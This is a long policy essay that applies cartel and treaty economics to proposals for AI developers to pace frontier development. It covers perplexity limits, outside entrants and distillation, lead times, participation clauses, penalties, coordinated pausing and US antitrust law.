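An evaluator still needs something to measure. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

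Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower number is better. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. If it typically gives the one that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

Perplexity is attractive to monitor because it is a single number, an evaluator can calculate it quickly, and every developer can run the same test on the same text. It would also give developers a precise threshold to coordinate on, and success in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments depended on having one.

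Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

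The last objection is the most serious for an agreement, and cartels faced the same problem. Stigler observed that a seller who wants to cut prices secretly often improves some other part of the deal instead. The Sugar Institute needed rules on everything from storage to delivery dates because refiners kept finding new ways to do this. A perplexity limit would need similar additions, such as limits on the computing used for reinforcement learning and a varied set of practical tests. Each addition would close a gap but also create another source of false alarms.

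Gaming is easier to deal with. A developer could lower its score by training on text that resembles the test, so an evaluator should choose new text each time and keep it secret until the test. The evaluator could then tell rivals only whether a model exceeds the limit. Publishing exact scores, as Anthropic did, helps researchers judge the measure, but regular publication would also show every developer how close its nearest rival is.

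## New entrants and firms that never signed

Evaluators can report only on developers that give them access. A safety agreement can also fail because of a company that never did, or one that did not exist when the others signed.

When a signatory leaves, the others at least know what it was doing and can withdraw something it valued, such as shared warnings. Its departure still endangers the agreement. *When Do Firms Leave Cartels?* (Hüschelrath, 2018) studied 615 firms in 114 cartels convicted by the European Commission. When one firm left, the whole cartel became substantially more likely to break down. Firms were also more likely to leave when demand was growing fast, as it is for AI.

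An existing rival that refuses to sign is easier to plan for than a new entrant, because the signatories can take it into account before they commit. In the simple coalition model, three of five developers gain from an agreement even though the other two don't sign.

A slowdown by the signatories may prompt someone to found or fund a new firm, which is harder to plan for than an existing one. The tests of internal and external stability compare payoffs among a fixed list of firms, so an agreement can pass both tests among today's five developers and still make it profitable for a sixth to enter.

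### How an agreement can attract a competitor

Suppose the two developers in the two-firm table are pacing, and a newcomer that would always race is deciding whether to enter. It would get at most 1 per period if the incumbents were racing, but up to 5, the lone racer's payoff, if they kept pacing. With a discount factor of 0.9, those payoffs are worth up to 10 and 50 in total. If entry costs between 10 and 50, the incumbents' promise to pace would therefore attract a newcomer that racing would have kept out.

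The incumbents would probably respond. If they start racing one period after the newcomer arrives, the newcomer gets 5 once and at most 1 in each later period, or at most 14 in total, so it enters only if entry costs less than 14. The newcomer should believe this threat, since a firm gets 0 by pacing against a racer and 1 by racing. But if entry costs 12, the newcomer enters anyway, the incumbents race, and the agreement ends. The incumbents could instead invite the newcomer to sign. That would preserve the pacing, but they would have to share the market with the newcomer, and the next one would expect the same offer.

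Cartels have threatened newcomers with price wars. The survey *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes shipping cartels that did this to small and financially weak entrants. A typical price war lasted about three months and halved prices to the ports the entrant served. If AI developers raced to drive out a start-up, that would be more dangerous than a price war and harder to undo.

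### When outsiders respond

Economists call the firms outside a cartel its fringe. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P, and the fringe supplies sP units. If the cartel holds back one unit, the price rises by 1/(1 + s) and the fringe sells s/(1 + s) more units. When s is 1, the fringe replaces half of whatever the cartel holds back. The fringe never replaces all of it in this model, because then the price would not rise and the fringe would have no reason to sell more.

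Environmental economists call the same effect leakage. When some countries cut their emissions, others may emit more, for instance because factories move there. AI developers outside an agreement could speed up if the signatories' customers, staff and investors moved to them. Their pace might not change if they are already developing as fast as their chips allow. They might also slow down if they depend on the leaders' models or were racing mainly to keep up.

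In the simple coalition model, outsiders do not respond to what the signatories do. Suppose instead that three of the five developers have signed, and that the other two respond to each unit of safety effort the signatories add beyond what they would do alone. The signatories foresee this response when they decide how much to promise.

| Outsiders' response to each extra unit | Effort by each signatory | Gain in total effort |
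|---|---|---|
| Speed up, undoing half of it | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Stand still | 3 | 6 |
| Slow down, adding half a unit | 4.5 | 15.75 |

If outsiders undo half of each extra unit the signatories do, the agreement loses seven-eighths of its effect, because the signatories also promise less. If outsiders undo two-thirds, each signatory does 1 unit, the same as it would have done with no agreement. If outsiders slow down too, even a little, a small agreement becomes much more valuable.

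These figures are based on the assumption that every firm's effort is equally useful. In AI, though, the danger depends largely on the most capable model, so an outsider that is well behind can speed up for some time before adding much danger.

### What ended real cartels

In the studies Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, cartels lasted about five years on average, with averages in individual studies ranging from 3.7 to 10 years. Among the international cartels that American and European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, and about twice as many lasted four to six years.

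The survey also collected the causes of breakdown in four samples of international cartels.

| Period | Cartel episodes | Entry or substitute products | Cheating and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1819–1964, first sample | 23 | 26% | 43% |
| 1819–1964, second sample | 29 | 41% | 59% |
| 1888–1984 | 54 | 33% | 33% |
| 1920–1939 | 71 | 15% | 24% |

Most of the others ended because of wars, prosecutions or other outside events. These samples do not separate secret cheating from open disagreement over who gets what. Levenstein and Suslow could separate the two in 19 industries that economists had studied closely. In those industries, entry was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of episodes, bargaining problems in about a quarter, and cheating in fewer than a tenth.

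That last figure is surprising because the theory of self-enforcing agreements focuses mostly on cheating. Levenstein and Suslow think successful cartels invest so much in monitoring and organising their members that cheating becomes a secondary problem. AI developers have not yet made that investment, so cheating may well be a bigger threat to them than it was to these cartels. Economists also tend to write case studies of cartels that lasted, leaving out many that cheating ended early.

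The vitamin B6 cartel shows how quickly outsiders can end an agreement. Chinese producers had 3 percent of the world market in 1991 and 48 percent in 1993. Roche, a member, later told the European Commission that by the first half of 1994 the cartel had recognised that it could not survive the Chinese imports and decided to stop. American salt producers repeatedly tried to form cartels in the nineteenth century, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because new producers could enter the market too easily.

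More recent estimates vary at least as much. *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil* (Burnier da Silveira, 2025) examines all 120 cartels that Brazilian authorities punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted 4 years on average, but the median was 1 year, and about a fifth lasted less than three months. Other studies listed in the paper give about 2 years for Korea, 5 for the Netherlands, 6.6 for South Africa and 8 for the European Union. All these cartels were illegal and the authorities caught them, so they may not be typical.

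An agreement among AI developers may not need to last as long as a cartel. Amodei wants an extra year or two before models become critically capable. The average cartel lasted longer than that, though the median Brazilian cartel might not have.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose outsiders developing at full speed would need nine months to reach the signatories' present capability. If the signatories develop at half speed, that gap closes by half a month every month, and the outsiders catch up in 18 months. If the signatories develop at three-quarters speed, the outsiders catch up in 36 months.

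| Signatories' speed | Outsiders catch up after | Progress the signatories make by then | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pause) | 9 months | 0 months' worth | 9 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 9 months' worth | 9 months |
| 75% | 36 months | 27 months' worth | 9 months |
| 90% | 90 months | 81 months' worth | 9 months |

The delay is always nine months, whatever speed the signatories choose, because outsiders developing at full speed would reach any given capability nine months after the signatories could have. The signatories can't extend that delay on their own. In general, if they have a lead of L months and develop at a fraction s of full speed, outsiders catch up after L/(1 − s) months. The signatories give up (1 − s) months of progress each month, so by then they have given up L months of progress in total.

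The signatories can still choose when to use their nine-month lead. If a dangerous capability is 12 months away at full speed, they can develop at 57 percent speed and reach it after 21 months, at the same time as the outsiders. If they wait until it is 3 months away, they can drop to 25 percent speed and reach it after 12 months. Waiting lets safety researchers spend the extra months on more capable models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then. But developers that wait need to know how far away the dangerous capability is, which nobody knows.

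All of this assumes that outsiders move at the same speed whatever the leaders do. In practice they can study the leaders' released models, copy their features, and use their outputs to train models of their own, which is called distillation. Suppose outsiders owe a fraction v of their speed to the leaders' progress. When the signatories slow down, the outsiders slow down too, by less, and the maximum delay rises from L to L/(1 − v). Outsiders that gain extra money and staff from the slowdown do the opposite. With a nine-month lead and signatories at half speed, the possibilities look like this:

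| Outsiders | Outsiders' speed | Catch up after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up by a quarter | 125% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Stand still | 100% | 18 months | 9 months |
| Owe a third of their speed to the leaders | 83% | 27 months | 13.5 months |
| Owe half of their speed to the leaders | 75% | 36 months | 18 months |

In the first row, even the six-month delay would disappear within another two years if the outsiders kept up their higher speed after taking the lead. The last two rows are probably too generous, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

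Slowing outsiders directly would make more difference than a longer lead. If chip controls or a crackdown on distillation held outsiders to three-quarters speed, the signatories could develop at the same speed indefinitely without outsiders catching up.

### How far behind are the outsiders?

The leading companies outside any American agreement are Chinese, and most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how far behind Chinese models are using an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, uses its own tests. The most recent figure, from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, covers only cybersecurity.

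| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

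The gap may soon grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The nine-month lead in the worked example is therefore near the top of the current range.

Other measures suggest that the US and China are almost level. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures are consistent with the estimates in months, since a 3 percent gain can take many months if scores rise slowly. Pacing calculations depend on the gap in months.

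The gap also depends on the ability being measured. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a popular chatbot ranking when it was released in July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, may explain the difference. If so, distillation transfers a leading model's conversational quality more easily than its most dangerous skills, and an agreement about those skills has more time before outside firms catch up than the chatbot rankings imply.

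Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic used this to argue for tighter export controls. It is also an argument for pacing, because followers that depend more on American models slow down more when American developers do.

All these comparisons use released models, so they leave out any models that either side keeps internal. An American developer with a much better internal model has a longer lead than the table shows, and its rivals cannot distil that model because they have no access to it.

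### What it takes to enter

Computing power is the largest barrier for new entrants. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The amount added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. To keep a fixed share of it, a company has to increase its purchases at the same rate, which few start-ups can do.

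A successful agreement would lower the barrier to new entrants. At the moment, a newcomer has to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing. If the signatories slow down, the frontier advances more slowly while chips and training methods keep improving. For example, if the cost of reaching a given capability halves every year, a frontier that stands still for two years will cost a quarter as much to reach.

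Investors already back AI companies that are behind the leaders. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. The market valued it at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at $65 billion by July, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of its GLM-5.2 model. The July valuation was about 620 times its 2025 revenue. Investors would presumably pay even more for a follower if the leaders had promised to slow down.

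China also has many candidates. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement depends on its members' lead over the fastest outsider, and having more outsiders makes it more likely that one of them does unexpectedly well. But the Chinese companies all share the same tenth of the world's computing, so they are probably less of a threat than two or three companies that each had a large part of it.

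Staff who leave a signatory can also found a new competitor. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei described leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020 with a group that became Anthropic's co-founders. Less than six years later, Anthropic was one of the leaders of the field. Departing staff take with them much of what the company knows about training models, which a newcomer cannot quickly buy. A slowdown would give impatient staff a reason to leave, and investors could then fund them to do the work their old employer had promised not to do.

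Anthropic's example as a new entrant is only partly alarming, since its founders have since done more than most to promote restraint. They also took years to reach the frontier, and they started when computing was far cheaper. Over the year or two that Amodei wants to gain, an existing Chinese company is a more likely challenger than a new American one, but over five years a start-up could matter just as much.

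### Is the lead long enough?

According to Berkowitz, Amodei wrote in September that pacing among democratic countries "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If democratic countries slowed by more than that lead, he expected projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead and endanger national security. In November, he added that a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

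With a seven-month lead, American developers could gain the extra year Amodei hopes for only if 42 percent of the followers' speed depended on them, and two years only if 71 percent did. He also wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, which is true only if something slows the Chinese companies as well. He wants export controls to do this. The Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his claim that his proposed measures would widen the lead significantly over the next 3 to 5 years. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier AI and that democracies have a substantial lead in it.

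The AI Futures Project thinks even that would be too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government was determined to race, the group would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing. This fallback is close to Amodei's plan. The two sides disagree mostly about how long it takes to learn to align a superintelligent AI, which nobody has done.

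Smaller measures would cause delays shorter than the present lead. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, or between half and about 70 percent of a seven-month lead. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would delay that automation by about four weeks if the company kept to the wait throughout. The AI Futures Project is also willing to start with domestic rules, and its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out tentative proposals for them.

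David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley responded to the September essay by arguing that a slowdown just lets adversaries without the same qualms catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took the same view. They are right that each month of delay uses up a month of the lead if the followers don't slow down too, but this doesn't show that the lead is worth more than the delay. A country that stays seven months ahead and then loses control of its AI has gained nothing from being first. The objection is also weaker if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, as many of its proponents believe.

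An international agreement would remove the limit, but Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. His objection has some merit, because a company that is behind has little reason to accept a common speed limit that would keep it behind for good. It has more reason to accept a common ceiling on capability, because it could catch up by reaching it. American companies would presumably prefer the speed limit. Export controls could make China more willing to sign by making the race look harder to win, or they could convince it that the proposal is a way for the United States to win.

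### Who benefits from keeping others out

Xiang also said that commercial interests were behind Amodei's proposals, and some American critics suspect the same. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw the models as a serious competitive threat. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a version of this suspicion.

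The history of cartels supports the critics' worry. Levenstein and Suslow found that the most successful cartels created barriers to entry, sometimes with a government's help. Salt producers obtained regulations that kept outsiders away, potash producers obtained an export tariff, and citric acid producers obtained protection against cheap imports.

A sincere safety agreement needs barriers to entry, just as a cartel does. If anyone can enter and race, the signatories' restraint achieves little, whether they wanted a safer world or higher profits. A proposal to restrict newcomers is therefore weak evidence of their motives. Incumbents would give stronger evidence of a profit motive if they exempted themselves from the limits or refused entry to a newcomer willing to accept the same limits.

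According to Lawfare, Amodei argues that rules should exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. That would protect most start-ups. But an exemption based on size would also cover a small, well-funded team until it reached the frontier, so it would be safer to base the exemption on what a company's models can do.

Even that leaves a difficult choice about whether to cover cheap models that are some months behind the leaders but still dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A rule strict enough to cover such a model would also protect the leading companies from some of their cheapest competitors.

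## Participation clauses, penalties, payments and the limits set by antitrust law

Developers cannot force one another to sign an agreement, so to attract more signatories they have to change what a firm gets by joining or staying out. Treaty negotiators have done this for more than a century. They have kept treaties from taking effect until enough countries joined, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and paid reluctant countries to sign. AI companies that used these methods would face a risk that countries do not, because customers can sue companies that agree to hold back.

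### Waiting until enough firms have signed

Under a minimum participation clause, an agreement binds nobody until a set number of parties have joined. If the agreement in the simple five-developer model requires all five to sign, each firm is pivotal, meaning that its signature decides whether the agreement takes effect. A firm gets 12.5 if it signs and 4.5 if it refuses, so it signs. Without the clause, it would get 16.5 as the only outsider.

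Under its participation clause, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 percent of those emissions, pulled out in 2001. The protocol then could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17 percent. Russia ratified it in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to back Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia's decisive position gave it a reason to join, but also let it bargain for something in return.

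If an agreement sets a low minimum number of members, no single member's withdrawal is likely to end it. According to FAO, one plant protection agreement for Southeast Asia and the Pacific has 22 signatories and ends only when fewer than three remain, so 19 could leave without ending it. With a high minimum, one unwilling firm can keep the agreement from taking effect. If each of five developers independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to sign, a clause that requires all five has only about a 59 percent chance of being met.

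| Signatures required | Chance that enough firms are willing | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 40.3 |
| 4 | 92% | 50.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 46.1 |

Requiring four signatures does best here. Requiring all five is better only if each firm is at least 94 percent likely to be willing.

These figures assume that the firms would let the agreement lapse, which a holdout may doubt. A threat of complete collapse hurts the firms that carry it out, and here each of the other four would lose 4.5 by giving up instead of going ahead without the fifth. The holdout can therefore expect to get its 16.5 after all. The threat is more believable in a treaty, because countries have to negotiate and ratify again to change such a clause, whereas five chief executives could change theirs in an afternoon.

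Fierce competition makes the threat to abandon the agreement easier to believe. If a developer that stayed out would take customers worth more than 4.5 from each of the other four, those four would rather have no agreement than go ahead without that developer.

Anthropic's conditional promise to delay is a minimum participation clause that one company wrote for itself. A joint clause would keep developers from waiting for one another, because every firm would sign the same text and start on the same day. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Developers could similarly set a threshold based on shares of the computing used for frontier training, so that a small start-up could not block the agreement.

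### Cutting off outsiders

Signatories can also penalize firms that stay out. In the simple model, a firm gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving an agreement of k firms, and a penalty of that size keeps everyone in. With five firms, the penalty must be 4, about a third of the 12.5 that each gets from full participation. With ten firms, it must be 31.5, nearly two-thirds of the 50 that each would get.

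The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out by banning trade with them in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products containing or made with those chemicals. FAO observes that the ban gave outsiders a reason to join and also stopped their exports from undoing the signatories' cuts. The second effect made the threat believable, because signatories benefited from carrying it out. The 1990 revisions required signatories to stop using 20 substances by the end of the century, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

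Barrett modelled bans on trade with countries outside an agreement in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997). He found that a believable threat of a ban can sustain full cooperation, in which case nobody has to carry it out. But when only two or three countries impose a ban, it barely hurts an outsider, and those countries lose most of their trade. Trade bans therefore work best alongside a minimum participation clause, which delays the ban until enough countries have joined.

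The economist William Nordhaus estimated the effect of a milder penalty in *Climate Clubs*, a 2015 paper. In his simulations, 15 regions choose whether to join a club whose members charge a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. Without a tariff, the club fails. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent is enough to get all 15 regions to join. A price of $50 requires a tariff of about 5 percent, and at $100 a large club is hard to sustain even with a 10 percent tariff. A small penalty can support a modest agreement, but more demanding agreements need larger penalties.

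AI developers have no use for a tariff. To penalize an outsider, they would need to withhold something it cannot do without, and chips are the obvious candidate. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites descriptions of TSMC as having a near monopoly in advanced chips and ASML a near-total monopoly in the machines that print them. One refusal to supply at that level could stop almost any newcomer. But a chip company loses revenue with every customer it turns away and gets little of the benefit. Although Nvidia signed the White House accord with the developers, it would probably want a government order before giving up a large customer for safety.

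*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict customers' access to computing during one. This would not affect an outsider with its own data centres. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build frontier models or invest in companies that do, so they would be cutting off their own competitors.

Large customers, such as banks and government departments, could refuse to buy from developers that lack an outside audit. That would hurt a company that depends on business contracts but have little effect on one that gives its models away. Insurers could also charge unaudited developers more. Unlike the customers, they would do so out of ordinary self-interest, because they would expect larger claims. But a rich company can do without insurance, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe.

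Only losing access to chips seems likely to be as large a penalty as the model requires, and governments already control chip exports. Competitors who agreed to deny an outsider its supplies would be organising a boycott. Alaga and Schuett advise developers in the United States not to retaliate in any way against firms that do not take part.

### Paying reluctant firms to join

The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 relied on payments. The seals bred on Russian and American land, but Canadian and Japanese crews hunted them at sea. This was so wasteful that by about 1900 the seals were nearly extinct. The treaty banned hunting at sea and left the harvest to Russia and the United States, which gave Canada and Japan a share of the pelts in return. Under the treaty's 1957 successor, the share was 15 percent, according to FAO. Each party's officials could also board and search the others' ships.

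The payments worked because the ban enlarged the total harvest, which left enough to compensate the countries that stopped hunting. Because the payments came every year, Canada or Japan would have lost future pelts by hunting at sea again. This gave both countries a reason to keep complying as well as to sign.

Payments alone cannot hold five identical developers together. Each could get 16.5 by leaving, so keeping all of them would take 82.5, but full participation produces only 62.5. If three firms commit never to leave, however, they can pay the other two 4 each, which brings those two up to 16.5. The three are left with about 9.8 each, compared with 6.5 in an agreement on their own. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco reached a similar result about countries in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, published in 1993. It is difficult to find three firms that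 will commit, because every firm would prefer to be one of the two receiving payments.

Rich countries in the Montreal Protocol were willing to pay the extra costs of developing countries that signed, and the treaty's 1990 revisions set up a fund to do this. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and members agreed to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined, which both did.

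A leading developer could offer money, computing power or a share of its future profits. OpenAI makes an unusual offer of this kind in its 2018 charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

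A promise like this could ease competition late in a race, when the leader is most tempted to cut corners because a rival is close behind. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. Felstead points out that the charter never defines a qualifying project or what counts as close. The charter also doesn't specify what OpenAI would get for helping, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. These terms are too vague for a rival to safely slow down in reliance on them.

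*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes paying for safety out of the gains from cooperation. A broker would arrange for pairs of laboratories to share computing, data and designs. Each deal would make both laboratories more valuable but also speed up the race, so the broker would charge a fee equal to the extra expected damage and spend it on alignment research. This fee is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm done to others. Participation would be voluntary, and laboratories would use the broker if its fee were lower than both the gain from the deal and the expense of arranging one themselves.

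Two laboratories might meet through the broker and then deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko proposes excluding them from later deals. Suppose each deal gains a laboratory 5, its half of the fee is 2, and one deal comes along each period. A laboratory that bypasses the broker saves 2 once but loses a net gain of 3 in every later period, so exclusion deters it if its discount factor is above 0.4. This assumes that excluded laboratories find no partners elsewhere, which may not hold with only a handful of frontier developers, because two that leave together may already have the partner they want in each other.

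The fee itself is a bigger problem. In Kapelko's formulas, the gain from a deal and the correct fee both grow in proportion to how much the deal raises the laboratories' value. The size of the deal therefore cancels out, and laboratories will pay the correct fee only if

V > Dλe<sup>−λT</sup>/μ,

where V is the average value of the two laboratories, D the damage from a disaster, λ the rate at which safety research progresses, T the time left before deployment, and μ the rate at which the laboratories' value grows. If λ and μ are both 10 percent a year and T is five years, D can be at most about 1.6 times the value of an average laboratory. A disaster that harmed the wider public would probably do far more damage than that. The correct fee would then put an end to all deals, and a lower fee would let the broker speed up the race by more than it paid for. Kapelko also concedes that the scheme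 backfires if too much of the research it funds makes AI more capable.

### Pausing together after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett propose that when a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, several developers should pause work. The model's developer would stop training and deploying it and any similar models, and stop publishing related research. The other developers would learn of the failure and do the same. They would all resume once someone had worked out what went wrong and the model had passed a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test it failed.

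The proposal has four versions. The antitrust ratings summarise the analysis in Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Penalty for carrying on | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Bad publicity | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Damages under the contract | High |
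| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all members | Damages under each audit contract | Moderate |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | None |

Voluntary pausing changes the payoffs least, but published test results let every developer see when its rivals ought to stop. That could be enough for the agreement to hold if the developers are in a coordination game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

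A pausing agreement adds damages that a court could enforce, which would work like the fine for racing in the two-firm table. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer could decide to pay the damages instead of pausing, and suggest tying them to the developer's revenue.

In the mutual auditor version, a single auditor judges which developers should pause, as METR could for Anthropic and OpenAI. Alaga and Schuett find this version the most promising for the near term. They think the law should eventually require pauses, which would replace the self-enforcing agreement.

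In every version, each member gives up more as membership grows. If each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of failing a test in a given year, at least one fails in 41 percent of years. Each member would therefore pause about four times as often as it would for its own failures alone. This gives developers a reason to help one another pass, for example by sharing safety research. But developers could also abuse the arrangement by triggering a pause to hold back their pursuers or to catch up with the leader.

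### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to restrict output, meaning how much the firms produce or develop.

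A coordinated pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. For that reason, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might treat it as illegal per se (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and firms cannot defend themselves by arguing otherwise. A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on people outside the market, but a company's lawyers could not count on that.

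Under US antitrust law, successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and customers and state governments can sue as well as federal agencies. EU law also makes anticompetitive agreements void. If a pausing agreement broke the law, the damages meant to keep firms in it would be unenforceable, because no court would make a firm pay for refusing to take part in an illegal agreement.

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They asked to represent paying customers across the country. They argue that the leaders' public endorsements of a slower pace amounted to an illegal agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

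The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. The endorsements were too vague to be strong evidence of one, and Felstead notes that courts do not treat competitors as conspirators merely because they watch and follow one another. The vagueness that made the endorsements shallow may therefore protect the companies in court. An agreement with a start date, notification duties, verification and penalties would hold better, but each of those features would also help prove that competitors had made a deal.

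By the same reasoning, the other devices carry different levels of legal risk. A company can pause alone, publish its test results, or adopt a public standard at little risk. Sharing safety research is also fairly safe. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already released, a limit that Felstead suspects may reflect fear of regulators. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are riskier than sharing research, since one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work. A minimum participation clause is riskier still because it explicitly makes each firm's restraint depend on the others'. Boycotts and payments to a rival for not competing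 are among the riskiest devices.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting. They may both be right, since developers can already do a good deal of joint testing without a waiver but cannot agree on a slower pace without one.

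The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would go further than Amodei asked. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval, and the notice would stay secret.

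Under the bill, companies that were sued would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any purpose other than safety was insubstantial. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal, so the bill would help developers slow down together but would not help them punish a firm that refused. Making a pause lawful would probably also let developers enforce it through contractual damages, which matters more for stability than the exemption itself.

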